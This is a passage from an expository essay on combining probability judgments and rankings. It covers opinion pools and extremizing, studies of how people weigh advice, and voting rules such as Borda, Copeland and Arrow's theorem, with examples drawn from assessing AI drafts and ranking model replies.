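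Whether even unanimity preservation is appropriate depends on what the members know. If three assessors read the same report and all conclude 0.9, the group's probability should also be 0.9. If they began at 0.5 and each reached 0.9 from independent evidence, the group's probability should be above 0.99.

Dietrich and List conclude that the linear pool can be defended as a fair procedure but not as a way of using evidence. They recommend the logarithmic pool when everyone has the same information and the multiplicative pool when each person's information is private apart from a shared background. Whether fairness matters depends on what the pooled probability is for. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, distinguish groups that want to form a consensus from decision makers who consult experts. Members of a panel that publishes a joint statement may reasonably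 want equal influence on it. An operator deciding whether to release a draft has no duty to give assessors equal influence, and should do so only if it makes the answer more accurate.

The verdict on the linear pool is probably too harsh. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, consider a decision maker who has their own probability and has specified only what they expect the experts' reports to be on average, not how the reports vary together. With one consistency condition, Bayes' theorem then gives a linear pool of the decision maker's probability and the experts' probabilities. If the decision maker instead treats the experts as conditionally independent, the result is a product formula. Treating the experts' reports as evidence can therefore justify a kind of linear pool, but this justification applies to someone who knows very little about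 the experts.

### Extremizing and overlapping evidence

On most panels, forecasters share some of their information but not all of it. In these cases the aggregator can extremize, which means pooling the reports and then moving the result away from the prior, further if the forecasters' evidence overlaps less.

Neyman explains the idea with a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Two forecasters have to say how likely the coin is to land heads tomorrow. Both start at 1/2. Each then sees one flip land heads and moves to 2/3, following Laplace's rule of succession, (heads + 1) / (flips + 2). If they saw the same flip, the group has seen one head in one flip and should stay at 2/3. If they saw separate flips, the group has seen two heads in two flips and should say 3/4. The linear and logarithmic pools give 2/3 in both cases, so their result needs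 extremizing when the flips were separate.

The multiplicative pool gives 4/5 here, which is too high even for separate flips. It would be right in a similar example from Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*. Somebody draws a coin at random from a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and two forecasters estimate the probability that it is the two-headed one. Again, each starts at 1/2, sees heads and moves to 2/3. If they saw separate flips, the correct combined probability is 4/5.

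The two examples differ in what the forecasters are predicting. If they are predicting which coin came out of the basket, then once the answer is known, one flip gives no more information about the other, so the evidence is independent given the answer. In Neyman's example, they are predicting tomorrow's flip. Even if someone knew it would land heads, the two earlier flips would still be related, because both depend on the coin's bias. The multiplicative pool therefore needs the forecasters' evidence to be independent given the answer, and looking at different things doesn't guarantee that.

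These cases all fit one formula. Writing ℓ for the logarithm of the odds,

ℓ(answer) = ℓ(prior) + d × [ℓ(logarithmic pool) − ℓ(prior)].

Setting d = 1 changes nothing, which is right when both forecasters saw the same flip. When d equals the number of forecasters, the formula gives the multiplicative pool. For Neyman's separate flips, d has to be about 1.6. For the three assessors with a prior of 0.5, d values of 1, 2 and 3 give pooled probabilities of 0.79, 0.93 and 0.98.

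Extremizing can move a probability away from the nearer of 0 and 1. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have found signs of rain, so the combined forecast should be higher than 30%, even though 30% is closer to 0 than to 1.

Satopää and Ungar also show that the problem with averages is general. A forecaster is reliable, or calibrated, if events to which that person gives 70% happen 70% of the time. Any weighted average of different reliable forecasts is unreliable and lies too close to the prior. In the example of the coins in the basket, both forecasters are perfectly reliable. When both see heads on separate flips, their average is 2/3, but the coin is two-headed in 80% of such cases. When one sees heads and the other sees tails,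 the second knows that the coin is fair and gives a probability of 0 that it is two-headed. The average is then 1/3, although the coin is never two-headed. The median has the same problem because it also stays within the range of the reports.

This result assumes that the forecasters are reliable. If people who say 0.9 are right only 80% of the time, averaging corrects some of their overconfidence by pulling the forecast towards the prior, and extremizing could make the forecast worse.

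In some cases, no pool can recover what the experts jointly know. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) describes two experts who each see a random bit, 0 or 1, and must predict whether the bits differ. Each says 1/2 whatever they see, although together they know the answer. The same could happen with medical advice if one assessor knows which of two drugs the advice recommends, another knows which of the two the patient already takes, and the advice is dangerous only if the drugs differ. Both might honestly say 0.5. The operator would have to ask them what they know, because their probabilities contain no useful information.

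### Accuracy

We can measure how much accuracy averaging loses with squared error, the squared distance between a forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). For the coins in the basket with separate flips, always saying 1/2 gives an average error of 0.25. A single forecaster reduces this to 0.167, averaging the two forecasts reduces it to 0.139, and someone who sees both flips reduces it to 0.100. Averaging therefore achieves 74% of the improvement over the prior that seeing both flips would give, compared with 56% for one forecaster.

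Neyman and Roughgarden worked out how much of this improvement a rule can guarantee when nobody knows how the experts' evidence is related. They assume only that the evidence has diminishing returns, defined in a way that rules out cases like the two random bits. For three experts, picking one at random guarantees 33% of the improvement that someone with all the evidence could achieve. Averaging guarantees 52%, and no rule that uses only the reports can guarantee more than about 56%. An aggregator who also knows the prior can extremize the average and guarantee about 60%. These are worst cases, so a rule will often do better. But no formula that uses only the reports can improve much on averaging's guarantee, and knowing the prior raises it more.

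Neyman reports that logarithmic pooling typically does better than linear pooling on real forecasts and that extremizing improves it further, and calls the combination state of the art. Earlier research cited by Neyman found that weights summing to 2 worked well. This corresponds to d = 2 in the formula above and would give the three assessors 0.93. Satopää and colleagues cite experiments in which extremizing improved group forecasts of international events, but they warn that researchers have usually chosen the amount of extremizing by trial and error on past data, which risks overfitting. A d of 2 that suited forecasters of world politics may be far too high for three annotators who have all read the same short draft.

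### Why simple averages often beat optimal weights

The simple average gives all forecasters equal weight even when some are better than others, yet it has long done nearly as well as more elaborate methods, and sometimes better. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, concluded from a large literature that simple combinations often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating predictions from experts*, described the gains of advanced methods over equal weights as marginal.

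The main reason is that an aggregator has to estimate the optimal weights, and the estimates are noisy. Suppose two people forecast a quantity, their errors are independent, and the average squared error is 1 for the better forecaster and 1.5 for the other. The best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which bring the squared error of the combination down to 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625. In general, if the better forecaster gets weight w, the error is

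0.6 + 2.5 × (w − 0.6)².

An estimated weight therefore has to be within 0.1 of the true weight to beat equal weights. If the aggregator estimates each person's accuracy from ten past questions and the errors follow a normal distribution, the weight will typically be off by about 0.15, and the expected error rises to about 0.65. It takes more than 20 past questions to match equal weights, and having many more gives an improvement of at most 4%.

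Larger groups with correlated errors require many more estimates. Ten forecasters, for example, have 10 individual error rates and 45 pairwise correlations. A method can fit all of these closely to past questions and still do badly on the next one.

Equal weights can do badly when forecasters differ greatly in skill. If the squared errors in the example were 1 and 9, equal weights would give 2.5, which is worse than ignoring the second forecaster, while the best weights would give 0.9. Even rough weights help in this case. McAndrew and colleagues describe a method by Cooke that weights experts by how well their stated probabilities matched past outcomes and gives zero weight to those who perform poorly. That seems sensible when there are enough test questions with known answers, as there sometimes are in annotation projects.

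None of this is evidence against extremizing, because the comparisons with optimal weights concern how to divide influence between forecasters, whereas extremizing concerns how far the group as a whole should move from the prior. Extremizing also needs only one extra number, rather than one for each forecaster, so the risk of overfitting is smaller, though still real. Averaging works best when forecasters see the same evidence and make random mistakes in reading it, because the mistakes cancel out, but it dilutes what each forecaster knows when they disagree because they have seen different evidence. Disagreement among real forecasters presumably has both causes.

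### What an aggregator needs to know

In principle, an aggregator could avoid choosing a pool by treating the reports as data and applying Bayes' rule to them. Dietrich and List call this supra-Bayesian pooling, which requires the probability of every possible set of reports in every possible world. They doubt that a group could obtain such a model or agree on one. Lichtendahl and colleagues propose a more manageable Bayesian rule that generalises several earlier ones. Neyman and Roughgarden object that models of this type assume a specific structure for what the experts know, so their results may not carry over to other cases.

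| Rule | What the aggregator needs besides the reports |
|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | Nothing |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | Nothing, but every report must lie strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Either pool with optimal weights | Each person's accuracy and how their errors are related |
| Extremized pool | The prior and a rough idea of how much the evidence overlaps |
| Multiplicative pool | The prior, and good reason to think the evidence is independent given the answer |
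| Supra-Bayesian pooling | A full model of what people would report in each possible world |

The multiplicative pool requires even more information if the assessors did not share a prior. Dietrich and List suggest combining the assessors' separate priors with a logarithmic pool and then adding each person's evidence, which requires finding out what each assessor believed before seeing that evidence.

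An aggregator who lacks this information could report a range. Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* discusses rules that turn probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 into the interval from 0.2 to 0.4. For the assessors, the interval would be 0.7 to 0.9. This shows their disagreement, but an operator with a threshold of 0.75 couldn't use it to decide what to do, and it excludes 0.98, which may be the right answer.

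Collecting the missing information is often more useful. An operator who keeps records of past drafts can estimate how many were unsafe, and can ask the assessors to mark the passage that worried them. Suppose half of such drafts are unsafe. If all three assessors marked the same sentence, the logarithmic pool's 0.79 is reasonable. If the two who said 0.7 marked one sentence and the third marked an unrelated one, the operator can count the shared finding once and combine it with the third assessor's, which gives 0.95. If they marked three unrelated sentences, the probability could be as high as 0.98.

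## How people combine other people's factual judgments

An operator could also look over the assessors' probabilities and choose a number by instinct. Psychologists and economists study which rules people apply when they do this, mostly by using questions whose answers the researchers know or can calculate, such as the number of calories in an orange. The researchers can then see how people combine others' judgments and how much accuracy they lose by doing it that way.

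### Averaging estimates

Suppose a meal contains 600 calories, and two people estimate 500 and 750. They are off by 100 and 150, or 125 on average. The average of their estimates is 625, which is off by only 25. The errors partly cancel because the estimates lie on opposite sides of the truth. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006) calls this bracketing. Whenever two estimates bracket the truth, the error of their average is smaller than the average of their errors, and the difference equals the smaller of the two errors. The average is also closer to the truth than the better estimate, unless one error is at least three times the other.

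If the estimates had been 650 and 750, both would have been too high, and their average, 700, would have been off by 100, the same as the judges' average error. So averaging two estimates is never worse, on average, than picking one at random, and it is better whenever they bracket the truth. The gains grow as more people contribute. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) collected students' estimates of the calories in various foods. A single estimate was off by 91 calories on average, the average of two by 74, and the average of six by 55.

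In three experiments, Larrick and Soll found that participants often wrongly thought the average of two judges' estimates would be no more accurate than a typical judge. The first experiment gave participants summary data, the second gave them specific cases, and the third asked them to reason in general terms. In all three, participants made the mistake less often when they saw or assumed a higher rate of bracketing, where the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. Making bracketing easier to see also reduced the mistake in the second experiment. A fourth experiment traced the mistake partly to faulty rules of inference and partly to difficulty in reasoning through the possible cases.

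The belief is correct when both judges err in the same direction, which may be why it is tempting. Everyday experience also does little to correct it, because someone who follows one adviser seldom learns how accurate the average would have been. The belief can do harm by giving people a reason to look for the best judge and ignore the rest. That works if one judge is far better than the others and people can tell which one. Otherwise it is less accurate than the simple average.

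### Averaging numbers and counting words

People who undervalue averaging in principle often still average the numerical probabilities they receive. In eight studies with 7,334 participants, Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, found that people combine verbal forecasts differently. If two advisers both say an event has a 60% chance, people tend to say 60%, but if both say it is "likely", people are more inclined to conclude that it is "very likely". Mislavsky and Gaertig call this counting, because each forecast seems to add to the last.

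In one study, participants predicted whether a stock would be worth more in a year. Chicago Booth reports that over 29% of those who heard "rather likely" from two advisers gave a more extreme forecast than either adviser, compared with roughly 10% of those who saw numbers. Even with words, then, most people did not go beyond their advisers' forecasts. The difference between words and numbers also appeared when participants saw the forecasts one after another, when there were more than two advisers, and when participants bet money on a football game. Mislavsky and Gaertig tested several explanations but did not find strong evidence for any of them.

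Either habit can be right. The answer should stay at 60% if the advisers share their evidence, but the multiplicative pool gives 69% if their evidence is independent given the answer and the prior was 50%. The format of a forecast doesn't show how much the evidence overlaps, so someone who changes method when advisers write "likely" instead of 60% will probably be wrong in one of the two cases.

Later studies by Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), reported in *Combining verbal forecasts*, suggest that counting depends on whether a phrase points towards or away from an event, as well as on how probable it sounds. Participants took "a chance" to mean about 42% and "not completely certain" to mean about 52%. Yet hearing "a chance" twice raised their estimates, and hearing "not completely certain" twice lowered them. Numerical forecasts also reinforced each other, though more weakly. Even two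 forecasts of 30 to 40% made the event seem more likely than one did.

Under the recommended rules, the dividing line between evidence for and against is the prior, which need not be 50%, so this pattern may be less odd than it looks. The direction of a phrase may hint at the prior. Teigen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people called a 30% chance of rain "unlikely" more often when it had fallen from 50% than when it had risen from 10%. If advisers choose their words this way, "a chance" suggests that the evidence raised their estimate, and two such reports from separate sources should raise the combined estimate further. This would justify some counting, although nobody has shown that people count for this reason.

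### Revising one's own opinion

Participants in these forecasting studies had little reason to defend an answer of their own, but people who have already formed an opinion use advice differently. Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007), in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, asked 170 students for the dates of 24 historical events. They showed each student the answers of two, four or eight others, drawn at random, and asked for a final answer, with a bonus for accuracy. The students kept their first answer about 40% of the time, although fewer than 5% of first answers were correct.

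When people had four or eight advisers, their final answers were best fitted by a rule that Yaniv and Milyavsky call egocentric trimming: drop the one or two opinions furthest from one's own and average the rest. With two advisers, the median fitted best, followed by egocentric trimming.

Under egocentric trimming, the result depends on who combines the estimates. Suppose three people date an event to 1850, 1870 and 1960. The person who said 1850 would drop 1960, average the other two dates and get 1860. The person who said 1960 would drop 1850 and get 1915. All three would get 1870 if they used the median instead.

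Advice still reduced the students' average error by 27% with two advisers and by 33% with eight. But they would have done better by taking the median of all the answers, including their own. With four or eight advisers, dropping the answers furthest from the group's centre also worked very well. Egocentric trimming, which drops the answers furthest from the student's own, did roughly as well as plain averaging in these larger groups, probably because it also removes some wild guesses. The students' actual answers were less accurate than egocentric trimming or plain averaging would have produced, so keeping their original answers probably hurt their accuracy more than ignoring distant opinions did.

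A second experiment measured how much weight people give their own answers. A computer generated two pieces of advice, one near the participant's first answer and one far from it. Equal weighting would give each of the three answers one third, but participants gave their own an average weight of 0.71. Those who knew more history gave theirs 0.83, and the others gave theirs 0.60. It makes sense for better-informed people to move less, but even the less informed group gave their own answers almost twice the weight that equal weighting would.

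### Combining without an opinion of one's own

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel studied how people combine estimates as neutral aggregators, with no initial answer of their own to defend. One group of students saw the name of a food, estimated its calories, and then saw five other people's estimates. A "blindfolded" group saw six calorie estimates for a food identified only by a letter.

| | Students who knew the food | Blindfolded students |
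|---|---|---|
| Average error of final estimates | 76.2 | 66.0 |
| Average error of the simple average of the six estimates | 55.2 | 54.9 |
| How often they kept the first estimate listed | 52.5% | 12.3% |
| Average confidence | 56% | 47% |

Students who knew the food saw six estimates, the first of which was their own. Their answers were slightly less accurate than the average of two estimates. The blindfolded students, who did not know the food, were about as accurate as the average of three. Not knowing the food made them more accurate, but they were less confident than the students who knew it.

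A second study shows that people favour their own opinion even when they haven't written it down. Students who saw the food's name and the advice together, without giving a first estimate, did just as badly, with an average error of 76.0. In a third study, students made a blindfolded estimate before learning which food it was. Most then changed their estimate, but they were still about as accurate as before, and more accurate than those who had known the food from the start. The order therefore matters, and someone who must form an opinion could at least combine the others' answers first.

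Even without opinions of their own, the blindfolded students did not combine other people's estimates well. Their answers were still 11 calories less accurate than a simple average. An AI system could be in either group's position. A program that sees only the reviewers' answers resembles the blindfolded students, whereas a language model that also reads the draft may well form its own view of it. These experiments do not show whether such a model would favour its own view as people do.

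### Noticing when sources overlap

Correlation neglect means treating reports that share a source as if they were independent. The mistake is understandable because people can see the reports but have to work out how they overlap. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel mention an earlier experiment in which agreement among interdependent sources made people overconfident, while independent sources left them less confident but more accurate. In other experiments, people averaged the forecasts they received and largely ignored how closely the advisers' evidence was related.

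Strueder and Windschitl (2024), in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, tested whether people would notice obvious overlap in advisors' information. Participants heard from two scouts, then estimated a tennis team's chances in a doubles match. The two players on each team were paired at random, so one player's skill was unrelated to the other's. In some rounds both scouts had watched both players, while in others each scout had watched a different player. If each scout watches a different player and both are encouraging, the team probably has two good players, and its chances are better than either scout said.

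In the first study, with 241 participants, the two scouts always agreed in the rounds that counted. After hearing the second scout, participants moved towards certainty by an average of 0.38 points on a nine-point scale when the scouts had watched different players, and by 0.22 points when they had watched the same ones. In the second study, where the forecasts differed slightly, the shifts were 0.36 and 0.22. Verbal forecasts again produced larger shifts than numerical ones, but participants took account of the overlap to a similar degree in both formats. The effect of overlap was weaker when the scouts expected the team to lose, and in the second study it was not detectable in those rounds.

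So people can take overlap into account, but probably don't do so enough. For two separate forecasts of 70% and a prior of 50%, the multiplicative pool gives about 84%. If the nine-point scale ran evenly from 0 to 100%, moving from 70% to 84% would be a shift of a little over one point, about three times the average shift participants made. The small shift when both scouts had watched the same players may be correlation neglect, or participants may have reasoned that a second scout's agreement made it less likely that the first had misjudged the players.

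The task was also unusually easy, with only two advisers and little else to think about. Strueder and Windschitl suspect that with more advisers, people would pay less attention to overlap because the level of agreement would be more noticeable.

### Forgetting the prior

People who know that two sources are independent can still combine them incorrectly if they don't know how to use the prior. In *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2026) asked students about a genetic trait found in a very small proportion of newborns. The trait is present in 70% of babies who test positive on test A and 20% of those who test positive on test B. They explained in plain language that the tests were independent given whether the baby had the trait, and asked how likely the trait was if both tests were positive.

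If 1% of newborns have the trait, the multiplicative pool gives odds of

(0.99 / 0.01) × (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.2 / 0.8) = 57.75,

or a probability of 98%. The second test's 20% sounds low, but with a prior of 1% it is strong evidence for the trait.

Only 3% of the 93 students who answered this version came close to the correct answer of 98%. 20% averaged the two figures and said 45%, 14% gave the higher figure, and 14% multiplied the two and said 14%. In two other versions, with different numbers or a different story, just 1% were right. Across the three versions, about 60% of students used one of a few simple formulas, none of which includes the prior. Piccione and Rubinstein did not pay for correct answers, and they warn against treating the exact shares as typical of people in general. Still, better incentives seem unlikely to eliminate such a widespread and large error.

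In another version, the trait's frequency was 20%. At that frequency, a positive result on test B adds no information, so the correct answer is 70%. About 17% of students gave that answer, though some may just have picked the higher number. Another 16% answered above 70%, which is reasonable for a rare trait but wrong here.

### Evidence that people reason well from votes

Human judgment looks much better in other research. Psychologists ran three online experiments with 886 participants in the United States, using a fictional game show in which a randomly chosen jury had voted on whether a statement was true. Participants rated how likely the statement was to be true. In the first two experiments, they saw the votes but not the statement.

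The psychologists compared the answers with three models. The simplest, which they call Bayesian, gives the probability as

(votes for "true" + 1) / (all votes + 2),

the formula that Neyman's coin example used for predicting the next flip. The second model multiplies the votes together as independent evidence, so only the margin of victory matters. The third uses the split itself to estimate how reliable the jurors are. A vote of 15 to 5 and a vote of 110 to 100 have the same margin, and the second model treats them alike. The first gives 73% and 52%.

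The first experiment used splits on which the models disagreed most. Participants' average answers correlated at 0.92 with the first model, 0.79 with the third and about zero with the second, although the gap between the first and third was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, which covered 225 splits, the first model again fitted best overall, but the other two fitted about a quarter of participants better. The third experiment used real trivia statements, so participants also had to use what they already believed. The first model was still the best single model, but it was the best fit for fewer than half of participants.

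These results show that people respond to votes systematically, and that most ignore the margin by itself. They don't show that people combine votes as accurately as possible, because the first model assumes that the share of jurors who say "true" directly indicates how probable the statement is. Condorcet's assumptions lead to quite different answers. If each juror is independently right 70% of the time, a majority that leads by 10 votes is right with a probability above 99.9%, whether the split is 15 to 5 or 110 to 100.

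People's answers are easier to defend when nobody knows how reliable the jurors are. A jury of 210 people who were each right 70% of the time would almost never split 110–100, so a split that close suggests that the jurors know little or have been misled in the same way. If each were right 52.4% of the time, a 110–100 majority would have only a 72% chance of being right. It is therefore sensible to trust a lopsided vote more than a close one with the same margin. But someone who thinks a 15–5 majority has only a 73% chance of being right is far too cautious if the jurors are competent and independent.

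The psychologists also point out that participants may not have used Bayes' rule. They could have reached the same answers much more easily by starting from an initial belief and moving towards the share of votes.

### Combining peers with different knowledge

Vote counts are simple partly because every juror has the same standing. In *Integrating Specialist Judgments With and Without Mentalizing* (Zhao and Bramley, 2025), participants instead combined guesses from peers who knew different things. Two jars held red, yellow and blue balls. Some of the computer-generated peers knew only how many blue balls each jar held, and others knew only how many yellow balls. Two peers saw a ball drawn from one of the jars, and each guessed which jar it came from. The participant saw their guesses but not the ball.

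An example with invented numbers shows why counting guesses can fail.

| | Blue | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar I | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Jar II | 4 | 8 | 8 |

Anna knows only the blue counts, so she guesses Jar I for a blue ball and Jar II for any other. Bella knows only the yellow counts, so she guesses Jar II for a yellow ball and Jar I for any other. If Anna says Jar II and Bella says Jar I, a majority vote is tied, because it ignores what their guesses reveal about the ball's color. Anna's guess shows that the ball isn't blue, and Bella's shows that it isn't yellow, so it must be red. Eight of the nine red balls are in Jar II, so Jar II is 89% likely.

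In the first experiment, participants knew the full contents of both jars. A Bayesian model that works backwards from the guesses to the ball best fitted 24 of the 101 participants, a simple vote count best fitted 29, and a vote count that can give a different weight to agreement between different kinds of specialist best fitted 33. The other 15 participants' answers looked closer to random. In the second experiment, participants knew only the number of red balls in each jar, and the Bayesian model best fitted 19 of 87. The tasks did not distinguish well between the two kinds of vote counting, so the totals for each are less informative than the small number of people who reasoned backwards.

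Even with these heuristics, about 81% of answers in the first experiment and 74% in the second favoured the same jar as the Bayesian model. In both experiments, most participants said that peers with different knowledge were more informative. But in the second, the model fitted to their answers gave slightly less weight to agreement between such peers than to agreement between peers who knew the same thing. Zhao and Bramley suggest that participants who couldn't tell how reliable the peers were may have been reassured when two similar peers agreed.

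### Which departures matter

The recommended rule for comparison differs from task to task, and so does the cost of departing from it.

| What people do | Recommended rule | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Give their own estimate most of the weight | Simple average or median | Costs accuracy, unless they know much more than their advisers |
| Leave out the prior when combining separate evidence about a rare event | Multiplicative pool | Costs a great deal of accuracy |
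| Use the median of a few estimates | Simple average | Harmless, and often helpful |
| Average numerical forecasts | Extremizing by the amount of separate evidence | Depends on overlap: right if the evidence is shared, too cautious if it is separate |
| Count verbal forecasts | Extremizing by the amount of separate evidence | Depends on overlap: right if the evidence is separate, overconfident if it is shared |
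| Follow the share of votes and ignore the margin | Condorcet's model with known accuracy | Depends on reliability: sensible if it is unknown, too cautious if voters are known to be competent and independent |
| Count specialists' guesses as votes | Bayesian reasoning about what each specialist saw | Depends on the case: often picks the same option, but can miss what a tie reveals |

The size of an error is a poor guide to its practical importance. Forgetting the prior produced by far the largest errors, but only because the trait was rare and the tests were independent. If the trait had been common, or the two tests had detected the same thing, averaging would have come much closer to the correct answer. Overweighting your own opinion produces smaller errors, but it probably affects far more decisions, because people who ask for advice usually already have some idea of the answer.

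## Rules for combining rankings and ratings

Researchers can check a calorie estimate against the true figure, but there is no true figure for a ranking that expresses what people want. They therefore have to judge a rule for combining such rankings by the conditions it meets and by whether its results seem reasonable. The five evaluators' rankings of three replies show why theorists disagree. Three evaluators ranked the replies A, B, C, and two ranked them B, C, A.

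### Five evaluators, two winners

In head-to-head votes, A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0. A is therefore the majority winner, or Condorcet winner, which is an option that beats every other option head-to-head. The Copeland rule scores each option by its number of wins minus its number of losses. It picks the majority winner whenever there is one, and it still gives an answer, possibly a tie, when there isn't.

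Scoring rules instead give each option points for its place on each person's list and pick the option with the highest total. Under the Borda rule, the points fall in equal steps, here 2, 1 and 0. Plurality gives a point for first place only. Antiplurality gives a point for every place except last, so the option with the fewest last places wins.

| Rule | What it counts | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
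| Copeland | Contests won minus contests lost | 2 | 0 | −2 | A |
| Plurality | First places | 3 | 2 | 0 | A |
| Borda | Points of 2, 1 and 0 | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| Antiplurality | Last places (fewest wins) | 2 | 0 | 3 | B |

B wins under Borda because of its 5–0 victory over C. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, an option's Borda score is the total number of votes it gets in its head-to-head contests, which is 3 + 3 = 6 for A and 2 + 5 = 7 for B. Copeland counts a unanimous victory the same as a narrow one.

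Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021), in *Interpreting the Will of the People*, describe every scoring rule for three options with a single number, s. First place earns 1 point, second place earns s and last place earns 0. Plurality sets s at 0, Borda at 1/2 and antiplurality at 1. If option A gets three first places and no second places, and option B gets two first places and three second places, A scores 3 and B scores 2 + 3s, so B beats A whenever s is above 1/3. A higher s favours compromise options, which most participants in their experiments also favoured.

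### Arrow's theorem

Sometimes there is no majority winner. If three evaluators rank the replies A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. Copeland and Borda both give a three-way tie. Such cycles would be common in large groups if all rankings were equally likely, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even small departures from that assumption can make them much rarer.

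In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could turn people's rankings into a group ranking while meeting a few modest conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the modern form of these conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | Head-to-head majority | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever rankings people submit | Yes | Yes |
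| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | No | Yes |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y | Yes | Yes |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no one whose strict preferences always become the group's | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y | Yes | No |

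Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule satisfies all five. The conflict is easiest to see with three evaluators and a rule that treats all people alike and all options alike. Independence then means that a 2–1 split must have the same effect on every pair of options. There are three possibilities:

- The two always prevail. The three rankings above then produce a cycle.
- The one always prevails. The same rankings then produce the cycle in reverse.
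- A 2–1 split always produces a tie. Suppose two evaluators rank the replies A, B, C and the third ranks them C, A, B. Then C ties with A and C ties with B, so A and B must tie as well. But all three evaluators prefer A to B, so this violates weak Pareto.

Arrow's full proof shows that treating people unequally doesn't help either, unless one of them becomes a dictator.

So no method can accept every possible set of rankings and meet every condition. But there are several ways around the theorem, so the political scientist William Riker's conclusion that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea seems much too strong. The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options, or when people's preferences are similar enough in structure. Suppose we can line up the replies from most cautious to most permissive, and each evaluator likes replies less the further they are from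 that evaluator's favourite. With an odd number of evaluators, majority voting then never produces a cycle, and the median evaluator's favourite is the majority winner. The five evaluators fit this pattern if the order is A, B, C.

Relaxing social ordering looks less promising. If we allow the group's ties to be intransitive but keep the other conditions, the only rules left give each person in some set a veto. Most familiar voting methods, including Copeland, violate independence instead.

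### Whether the third option is relevant

Suppose the two evaluators who put B first change their lists from B, C, A to B, A, C. Nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B, but the Borda scores are now 8 for A and 7 for B, so A wins. Condorcet objected to this in a passage that Ambuehl and Bernheim quote, complaining that Borda's method "relies on irrelevant factors to form its judgments" because it uses votes that compare Peter or Paul with Jack to decide between Peter and Paul.

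Borda defended his method by arguing that ranks give some information about how strongly people feel. If a voter ranks three candidates A, B, C, we have no reason to think B is closer to A than to C, so we should treat the two gaps as equal.

Both arguments make sense in the five-evaluator case. B would give more total satisfaction than A if the two evaluators who prefer B care, on average, more than 1.5 times as much about the difference as the three who prefer A. Borda counts the two evaluators' preference as twice as strong because they ranked C between B and A, while the other three ranked A and B next to each other. That is a sensible guess if C was a randomly chosen reply of middling quality, but a poor one if somebody chose C deliberately or if C is very similar to B.

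The best argument for independence given here is that rules which violate it tend to be easy to manipulate. Arrow's own arguments are not very convincing. One is that when a candidate dies after the vote, the choice among the survivors shouldn't depend on what people thought of the dead one. But nobody's preferences change in that case, and the condition is about what happens when preferences do change. Another is that we can only observe preferences among options that are really available. Gerry Mackie replied that in the 2000 US presidential election, voters' views on Abraham Lincoln had no bearing on whether they collectively preferred Gore to Bush, but Ralph Nader was on the ballot, and their views on him were as observable as any others.

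Condorcet also had an example with 81 voters.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | A, B, C |
| 1 | A, C, B |
| 29 | B, A, C |
| 10 | B, C, A |
| 10 | C, A, B |
| 1 | C, B, A |

A beats B by 41 votes to 40 and beats C easily, but B wins the Borda count by 109 points to 101. A would win under another scoring rule only if that rule gave more points for second place than for first, because A has 31 first places and 39 second places, while B has 39 first places and 31 second places.

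The mathematician Donald Saari thinks B is the right answer. Thirty of the voters form a perfect cycle, in which ten each rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Three more form a cycle in the opposite direction. If the voters in each cycle cancel out, 48 remain, and they prefer B to A by 28 to 20. This argument will only persuade someone who already agrees that cycles cancel out. Within the group of thirty, A beats B by 20 to 10, and a supporter of majority rule would say that those votes count like any others. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proved that no rule that always picks the majority winner can also ignore such cycles.

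A rule that always picks the majority winner when one exists can also give a group of voters a result they like better if they don't vote. Hervé Moulin proved that this sometimes happens under every such rule when there are four or more options.

### Near-duplicate options

Two options are clones if everybody ranks them the same way relative to every other option. A rule satisfies independence of clones if adding a clone never changes whether an option outside the set of clones wins, or which one wins.

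In the five-evaluator example, C is a clone of B, since three evaluators rank both below A and two rank both above it. Without C, Borda picks A over B by 3 to 2. Adding C, which all five evaluators consider worse than B, makes B win. Anyone who wanted B to win could therefore submit a slightly worse copy of it.

Under plurality, a clone hurts the option it resembles. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Listing the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options splits its supporters evenly, so the Indian restaurant wins with 48%.

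Copeland has the problem too. Suppose we add a near-copy of A to the three-way cycle, just below A on every list. C gains a victory and B gains a defeat, so B drops out of the tie.

Independence of clones probably matters more for AI than for elections, because a language model can easily write two almost identical replies to one prompt, while political candidates are rarely that similar. Conitzer and colleagues consider it important for chatbots for this reason, especially because reward models can rank replies the way the Borda count does.

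### Strategic reporting

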